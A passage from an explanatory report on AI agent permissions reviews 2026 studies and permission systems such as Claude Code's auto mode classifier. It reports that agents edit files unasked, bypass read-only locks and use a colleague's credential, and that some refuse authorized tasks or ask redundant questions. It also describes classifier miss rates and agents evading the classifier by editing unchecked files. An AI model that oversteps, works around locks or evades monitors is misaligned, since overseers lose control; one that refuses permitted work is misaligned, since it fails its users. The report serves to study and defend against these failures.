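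Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. Asking may not explain the difference, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the boundary is easier to notice.

### Doing more than the request called for

Emily's agent turned a request for advice into permission to act. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 for this tendency in November 2026. Models often behave differently when they recognize a test, so Lim and Neo started from 100 real coding sessions. They cut each session partway through and continued it for up to three exchanges, with another model playing the user and inventing the computer's responses.

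In one condition, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 changed files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked how feasible something was, and DeepSeek answered that it had already implemented it. Some of these changes were minor, and a human reviewer objected to three of ten verdicts because the agent had edited only comments or documentation. When the sample is weighted to the full set, the reviewer would have upheld only 55% of the positive verdicts.

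Another condition tested how models respond to an unexplained barrier. The agent needed to edit a file, but the computer reported that it was read-only. Each of the three models tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, for example by changing the file's permissions. Their messages described the lock as something to fix, which is an understandable reading because files can become read-only by accident.

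Lim and Neo then repeated the test with a written project rule that prohibited editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped trying to bypass the lock. Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions, and its reasoning in one included "I'm told not to modify it, I need to work around it."

Two of the models thus followed a rule resembling default-allow. They treated the lock as an obstacle until somebody stated the prohibition in words, then obeyed it. Kimi K3's remaining violations are a different kind of failure, which no default would prevent. Locking a mailbox's access settings without explanation may be a weaker signal than it seems to the owner.

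In a third condition, the agent's own login failed and a colleague's valid login was in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's login in only 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, although in some sessions the agent never found it. Across all conditions, about seven in ten sessions received the lowest possible score for overeagerness. DeepSeek V4 Flash both played the user and judged the results, which may have affected the figures for the related model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

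Agents also act when the right response is to do nothing. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave five models 200 bug reports about problems that someone had already fixed. The agents proposed unwanted code changes in 35% to 65% of cases. They stopped only when the instructions explicitly presented inaction as a way to succeed. A default-deny rule would not have prevented these changes, because users deploy such agents to edit code.

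Reading more data than a task requires is a milder form of the same tendency. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests in eight areas, such as banking and healthcare, with six tools in each. For example, an agent asked for an account balance needs one tool, but it may also fetch the transaction history and card details. Each request had a precise, a moderately specific and a vague version, all of which needed the same tools. The models called almost no extra tools when requests were precise, but 2.7 times as many tools as they needed when requests were vague.

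Zhang, Wan and colleagues propose an explanation that applies the earlier rule for when to act to each tool separately. If leaving out a needed tool is nine times as bad as calling an unneeded one, an agent should call every tool that has more than a 10% chance of being needed. A precise request makes one tool very likely to be needed and the rest unlikely, while a vague request gives several tools a moderate probability, so more of them pass the threshold.

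The researchers also correctly predicted that changing how randomly a model picks its words would make little difference. They present the rule as a way to organize the results and don't claim that models perform this calculation.

Human annotators judged most of the tool calls that agents made beyond the literal request to be unwanted or neutral, though a user may welcome the extra information. Listing the exact permitted tools in the prompt substantially reduced these extra calls without lowering the share of needed tools that the agent called, but whoever writes the list has to know in advance what the task needs. Another method avoids this requirement by having the agent justify each planned call from the request and dropping the calls it can't justify. This reduced excess access to private data by 43%, and dropping the calls accounted for most of the reduction.

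### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

When an agent has permission to use several tools, least privilege means using the one with the narrowest access that works. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents do this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task offers three tools with narrow access and three with broad access, and any of the six can do the job. The narrow tools may fail for reasons unrelated to their access, such as a dropped connection. An agent makes a mistake if it uses a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones.

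Six of eleven models made this mistake in more than 30% of tasks. Small open models did worst, and Qwen3-8B made it in 64.9% of tasks. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Most of GPT-5.2's mistakes came after a narrow tool had failed. It chose a broad tool immediately in 5 tasks, after one failure in 13, and after two in 35. The PocketOS agent also turned to a more powerful credential after its own had failed.

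*ToolPrivBench*'s definition is strict, since an agent that has seen two narrow tools fail may reasonably doubt the third. But the failures were unrelated to access, so broader access was not a sensible remedy. An email assistant would make the same mistake if it failed twice to archive a message because the server was slow and then deleted the message.

*FORTIS* (2026) describes another way models make the same mistake. When a request concerned several items, they picked a tool that works across everything, although they could have used a narrow tool once for each item.

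Agents appear less likely to persist with a blocked task when they have a way to report that they are stuck. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) inserted twelve kinds of blocker into repair tasks that agents could otherwise solve, and tested eight models in October 2026. In nearly every run that needed outside help, the agent gathered enough evidence to know it, yet a third of these runs continued until the budget ran out. All the unsafe requests the researchers detected came after the agent had that evidence. A tool for handing the problem to a person reduced the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, which suggests that many agents had continued because they lacked an alternative.

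### Training agents for restraint

Training models to refuse harmful requests does not reliably teach them least privilege. Yang, Bu and colleagues applied one such training method to two small models. The first model's score for harmful behavior fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of choosing needlessly powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The second model's score for harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its rate of choosing needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests and choosing the narrower of two legitimate tools appear to be separate skills.

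The researchers then trained models for the second skill, first with worked examples of comparing tools by access and retrying after a temporary failure, then through practice with rewards. Success with narrow tools earned the most, switching to a broad tool after a real effort was acceptable, and switching without trying a narrow tool brought the largest penalty. On new tasks of the same design, Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, while its scores on tests of general ability hardly changed. Written instructions to prefer narrow tools had a smaller effect, which weakened once tools began to fail.

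Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, examined in August 2026 whether restraint carries over to unfamiliar kinds of task. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 1,500 tasks in a real computing environment. A program rates each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions:

- changing data;
- running code;
- reaching outside the environment;
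- reading secrets;
- affecting many things at once;
- leaving lasting effects.

Every task also has an envelope, the amount of each that is enough to complete it. Only the amount above the envelope lowers the model's reward. If the task is to read a bug report and suggest a fix, the envelope for changing data is zero, so editing a file counts as excess. If the task is to copy a record into a database, writing to the database is within the envelope. The model is also rewarded for finishing the task and for handing it to a person when appropriate, so it can't score well by doing nothing.

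In the table, a safe success is a run that completes the task correctly without exceeding the envelope.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe successes on 500 new tasks | 64.4% | 98.5% |
| Runs that succeeded but exceeded the envelope, same tasks | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Safe successes on the 200 of these from unseen task families | 67.5% | 100% |
| ToolPrivBench, needlessly powerful tool chosen | 45.2% | 45.0% |
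| ToolPrivBench, with an instruction to prefer narrow access | 41.2% | 37.9% |
| FORTIS, needlessly powerful action chosen (second task) | 43.3% | 40.7% |

The perfect score on unseen families is impressive, but those tasks used the same interface and style of automatic checking as the training. Most of the gain in safe successes came from tasks that the untrained model had failed to complete, and only a small part came from restraint. Tu and Tu trained the model three times and used some of the 500 tasks in the table to select the most successful version. The other two versions reached about 86% on that subset, so repeating the training might produce considerably worse results than those in the table.

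The improvement nearly vanished on tests that other researchers had designed. Tu and Tu therefore trained the model on another 400 tasks, half of them modeled on ToolPrivBench's situations but not copied from them. Its rate of choosing needlessly powerful tools on ToolPrivBench fell to 38.1%, or 26.7% with the instruction to prefer narrow access. The training apparently works for the kinds of situations it covers, and a clear instruction helps it carry over to others. Tu and Tu conclude that such training should supplement permission checks, not replace them.

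### Withholding permitted actions and asking too much

Fewer studies measure the opposite mistake. Most of the studies above record whether an agent finished its task, but they don't test how often it holds back from an unusual action that the user would accept. Tu and Tu mention one exception, the AuthBench benchmark, in which leading models had to set permissions before starting a task. The models granted access the task didn't require and withheld some that it did require.

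The fullest figures come from *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, September 2026), which uses families of tasks that share the same tools and steps but differ in whether the work looks risky and whether the agent is authorized to do it. The most relevant here are tasks that look dangerous but are authorized, and tasks that look routine but involve something forbidden.

| Model | Authorized tasks that look risky: completed | Unauthorized tasks that look routine: handled safely |
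|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 allowed almost nothing forbidden but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking tasks it was authorized to do. Not all of its failures were refusals, because agents also fail tasks for ordinary reasons. But in comparisons of matched tasks, failing only the authorized one was the most common kind of failure in 16 of the 17 systems tested. A module that reviews the model's reasoning before each action raised completion of the authorized tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points in ten systems. It also made the agents slightly better at avoiding forbidden actions, so part of the over-restriction was not necessary for safety.

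Kimi K3 handled 99.5% of the forbidden tasks safely here, but in Lim and Neo's study it edited files more often than any other model when users had only asked questions. Evidently, a model can be cautious about suspicious-looking work and still do more than an ordinary request asks for. For example, a mailbox assistant could refuse to delete a folder its owner told it to delete, yet archive messages nobody mentioned.

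*BLINDSPOT* (September 2026) includes a separate judgment of whether an agent refused a legitimate, safe request without a valid reason. Such checks are still unusual in tests of agents that use tools.

Agents can also hold back after a user has approved an action. In November 2026, Deng, Lu and colleagues, in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 100 customer-service cases each. Each case ran twice, once with the user approving an action and once with the user rejecting it. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions and left 7 of the 300 approved ones unfinished. In one case, GPT-6.1-Sol canceled one of two orders and then asked again about the other, which the user had already approved. Some repeated questions were reasonable, such as one about a price difference the user had not seen.

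The software around the model caused far more of these failures. CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, recorded approvals correctly but failed to resume half of the 672 approved actions after a pause. To the user, this looks just like an overcautious agent.

There is little evidence on whether agents ask good questions, and it is not encouraging. *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) tested computer-use agents working for simulated users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, where most of these omissions occur, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Of all 609 questions the models asked, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest were irrelevant to what the user needed.

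The earlier calculation about when to ask assumed that the owner answers correctly, but the benchmark's simulated users gave answers that contradicted the task in 9% of cases. Those runs scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

On tasks that involved taking an action, the agents asked in 78% of cases when the user said they wanted to review the action first, mostly to confirm it, compared with 16% when the user told them to go ahead. A mailbox owner who wants the assistant to check before sending anything should therefore say so rather than count on the assistant to ask.

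## Permission systems that vary the default with the consequences

A mailbox owner who tells the assistant to check before sending anything still depends on the model to obey. The program that carries out the model's actions can enforce the same limit, and it can allow minor actions by default while stopping those that could do lasting harm.

Claude Code's auto mode is one such system. Claude Code used to ask the user before every file edit and command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this cautious default meant that nobody could start a long task and walk away. Some users switched off all the checks instead. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with an automatic check. In August 2026 it became the starting mode on Anthropic's plans for individuals and teams, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended this to every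 plan.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides actions into three groups:

- Reading and searching change nothing, so they run without a check. So do commands that the user has specifically allowed.
- Edits to files inside the project also run, since the user can review them later in the project's version history.
- Everything else, including most commands, web requests and edits outside the project, goes to a classifier, a separate language model that approves or blocks each action.

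The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Claude Code hides the agent's explanations from it so that they can't influence its decision. It also hides the contents of files and web pages, which could contain planted instructions. But without this information, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

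According to Anthropic, the classifier applies its rules in a fixed order:

1. Hard-deny rules block an action whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending private data to outsiders.
2. Soft-deny rules block destructive or risky actions, such as changes to a live service, unless one of the next two steps lifts the block.
3. Allow rules make exceptions to the soft-deny rules, for example for installing software packages that the project already lists.
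4. Explicit user intent lifts any remaining soft block, but only if the user's message describes the exact action.

Auto mode is default-allow for kinds of action, since any action that matches no block rule goes ahead, but default-deny for destinations. The classifier initially trusts only the project's folder and its linked remote repositories, and it treats every other destination as external until the user lists it as trusted. This split makes sense because designers can describe the main kinds of damage in a few dozen rules but can't list every address an attacker might control.

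A general request doesn't count as explicit intent. "Force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which overwrites the shared copy of a project's history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't, because the user has chosen only the goal and the agent has chosen the method. If a goal authorized every means to it, the soft-deny rules would block almost nothing. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

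Suppose the mailbox system sorted actions in the same way.

| Undemonstrated action | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write a draft | None | Goes ahead |
| Set a reminder | None | Goes ahead |
| Reply outside | Soft deny, unlisted recipient | Needs the owner to ask for that reply |
| Forward outside | Hard deny | Stays blocked even if the owner asks |
| Delete | Soft deny | Needs the owner to name the message |
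| Change access settings | Soft deny | Needs the owner to name the change |

With no further instructions, this system treats all six actions as the owner would like, which neither plain default did. It succeeds because this owner's wishes happen to match the likely harm of each action. The system would be over-restrictive for an owner who wanted every customer answered, until that owner listed customers as trusted, and it would overreach for an owner who disliked reminders.

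### Anthropic's own error figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Size | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% wrongly |
| Real cases of overreach | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is nine of 52 cases, a small enough sample that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

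In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example because the user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) or had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording it tried did more harm than good.

The classifier checks actions in two stages to keep its false-block rate low. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking, then reasons at length about whatever it flagged. The quick pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreach. Adding the second stage greatly reduces interruptions but makes the system somewhat less safe. Even with a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 100 actions has about a one in three chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors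 are independent. Claude Code therefore gives the agent the reason for a block and lets it try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it prompts the user.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, so whether it is better than manual review depends on how people actually answer permission prompts.

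Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they read some questions closely. Many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users have written standing permissions for commands. Many of these permissions cover any Python program, which allows almost anything.

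To test this directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

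The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so the 13.6% may understate how careful people are with their own files. The test didn't measure how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier would have refused.

Self-reports are less alarming. Among 107 software practitioners who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If Anthropic's testers generally did the same, more of them should have stopped a clearly dangerous command.

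Careless approval changes the earlier calculation about when to ask. If the owner approves 86.4% of forbidden actions, as the testers did, asking about the apparent duplicate message is worth about −42 instead of 0.85, so the assistant would do much better to leave the message alone.

### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results and commissioned the outside work it reports. Apollo Research, a safety company, supplied synthetic attacks, and the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. In a test by another firm, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance and is weak evidence about the classifier.

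Auto mode did worse in a study without such a commission. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose target, extent or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project, which the classifier does not check. Even among the other 160, it missed 70.3% of the actions that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

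The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so Ji and colleagues don't regard their figure as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. But their test did expose a gap. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that auto mode doesn't check. In the mailbox, blocking the assistant from changing the access settings would achieve little if it could edit the file that stores them.

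*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) examines a different weakness, which is that a command's wording may not show what it does. For instance, a command that appears to clear out temporary files may run a project script that also deletes the source code. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network connection and records what changed. A language model then compares those changes with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why the model rejected them.

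The researchers ran two sets of tasks. In one, a plausible request could lead to harm such as a leaked password. In the other, a harmless-looking tool secretly destroyed a file, and each task had a matching version in which the tool was safe.

| | Harm in 682 plausible tasks | Harm in 102 tasks with a hidden danger | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
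| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own program | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Neither the agent nor the classifier in this test was an Anthropic model, so the figures apply more to auto mode's design than to the product customers use. The middle two rows give the fairest comparison because both systems ran in the same program with the same models.

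Caper's advantage comes from observing the effects of commands instead of predicting them. When a model predicted what each command would do, harm also fell sharply, but the system blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. It was uncertain about effects, so it refused nearly everything that might be dangerous.

A trial run works only if the system can undo it. An email system could delete a message in a copy of the mailbox, check whether another copy of the message remained, and then decide whether to allow the deletion. It can't test a reply to a customer by sending it, because it can't take the reply back.

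### Rules that users write in advance

Users could also decide which consequences need a check. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared this idea with two alternatives in August 2026. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

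One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model filters first | User's own rules |
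|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. The difference from the first group was statistically significant, but the difference from the second was not after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not reliably save time when the total included the time spent writing them.

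Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The breadth of the categories partly explains why people chose "ask", because a "never" rule for spending would also have stopped the airport ride that the task required. It doesn't explain the choices about private information, where 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and 10 chose "never", even though "never" would have blocked only overreach.

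Some of these approvals may have been sincere, since the study counted actions beyond the task as overreach even if the participant would have welcomed them. Across the three groups, 98 of the 109 people who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight approved it, so many of them were probably willing to permit the call. But when the system asked, participants also approved 24 of the 56 overreaching actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

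The study was a simulation with no real money or messages at stake, and its three designs differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Participants felt equally in control in all three groups, so an owner's confidence in their own rules is a poor guide to how well those rules work. The study suggests offering narrower rules based on repeated answers, such as always allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones.

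### Predicting the user's answer

A system can also ask fewer questions by learning from earlier answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), participants decided whether an imaginary assistant could share particular personal data with particular tools. The researchers built a predictor from 7,563 decisions by 181 people (5,244 approvals and 2,319 refusals). It used a language model that read each person's earlier decisions, along with suggestions drawn from people who had answered similarly.

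The predictor was right on 85.1% of requests it hadn't seen, compared with 69.3% for always guessing "share". With no earlier decisions to go on, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than always guessing "share". Decisions about one to four earlier tasks raised it to 77.7%. Its most confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but they covered only 25.9% of requests, so the user would have to answer the rest.

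These figures cover only the "always share" and "never share" answers. They leave out the answers that were hardest to learn from, in which participants decided for one occasion and asked the assistant to check again next time. Those made up more than half of all answers.

A refusal can show that a learner's guess about the permitted set is too large, which approvals alone can't. If the owner approves a reply to Dana in legal, the four readings of the recorded reply to Sam narrow to "anyone with a company address" and "anyone who writes in". If the owner then refuses a reply to a customer, only "anyone with a company address" is left. More replies to Sam would not have ruled out any of the readings, because all four permit them.

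That reasoning assumes that every answer is deliberate. Suppose the owner approves 97% of acceptable requests and 86.4% of unacceptable ones, the latter being the rate among Anthropic's testers. An approval is then only 1.12 times as likely for an acceptable request as for an unacceptable one, while a refusal is about 4.5 times as likely for an unacceptable request. It takes 14 approvals to outweigh one refusal, and more if the owner clicked through several of them in a row without reading.

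A refusal can also apply to only one action. The owner may reject a reply to a customer because it gives the wrong price, without objecting to answering customers. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems let people distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. It also advises against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

Average accuracy hides large differences between people and between requests. One participant shared data freely for travel, health and smart-home tasks but refused for finance, shopping and social media. The predictor carried answers over from one group of tasks to the other and was right only 49.0% of the time. A mailbox assistant could make the same mistake if it inferred from many approved labeling requests that the owner would also approve a deletion.

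The harm from such a mistake depends on the type of data or action. Suppose a confident prediction of "share" is wrong 5.6% of the time. Under the earlier rule for when to ask, the assistant can share without asking if the harm from a mistake is 1, as it might be for someone's taste in music, but should ask if the harm is 1,000, as it might be for a bank password.

Predictions are probably least reliable where mistakes matter most. Participants' answers about music history varied so little that about 98% of them must have agreed. They split almost evenly on account credentials, so other people's answers are a poor guide there. A sensible system would require much higher confidence for sensitive data, or always ask the user.

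### Who sets the boundary, and who finds the mistakes

Some systems use fixed rules instead of a model to judge actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform where AI agents run scientific computing jobs, lets an agent edit files in the user's workflow and data folders. The platform asks the user before the agent writes anywhere else in the home folder, because the agent could loosen its own permissions by changing its configuration there. It also asks before the agent submits any job, even if the user has switched off routine questions. Such a system can't adapt to the user's request, but the user can predict what it will do.

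| Design | Who sets the boundary | What happens to a new action | How someone corrects a mistaken default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Anthropic, with additions by the user or employer | Goes ahead unless it matches a block rule or reaches an unlisted place | The user sees a blocked action and permits it or adds a rule |
| Caper | A language model, from the request and the observed effects | Runs on a copy first | The agent receives the reason for a block and tries another way |
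| User-written rules | The user, by kind of consequence | Follows the rule for its category, or runs if no category fits | The user changes the rule |
| Predicted decisions | A model, from past answers by this user and others | Follows the prediction, or waits for an answer if confidence is low | New answers enter the record |
| *PegasusAI Studio* | The platform's developers | Goes ahead in chosen folders, otherwise waits for the user | The user refuses at the prompt |

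Users can easily correct auto mode when it is too restrictive. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, and the user can mark one to be retried, state their intent more precisely, or add the destination to the trusted places. After several blocks, Claude Code offers to draft a list of trusted places from the project and recent sessions. These corrections all loosen the limits. When the classifier wrongly allows something, the user gets no message and may learn of it only from the damage. Saltzer and Schroeder used this asymmetry between the two kinds of error to defend refusal as the default. Showing the user a weekly sample of approved actions would give them a chance to tighten the rules too.

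Tightening them is also harder than it looks. A user can tell Claude Code to always ask before a push, which uploads changes to a shared server. But the rule matches the text of the command, so the same push written with an extra option goes through without a question. In a company, one developer's exception can override a soft-deny rule set by the employer. Exceptions cannot override hard-deny rules or a separate list of prohibitions that Claude Code applies before it consults the classifier.

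Other systems offer fewer ways to reverse a decision. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two others learn from each answer and apply it to future cases. Users cannot prevent or undo this, so one careless approval could govern an agent's behavior indefinitely.

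Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With email permissions set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created a draft without asking, and later explained that it had inferred permission from the request. The mailbox owner would have welcomed the draft, but the chatbot was supposed to ask first, and only withdrawing the tool would have restored that protection. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, old sessions kept any folder access the user had granted. The researchers found no way to revoke it permanently except through the operating system, where that was possible, or by uninstalling the app.
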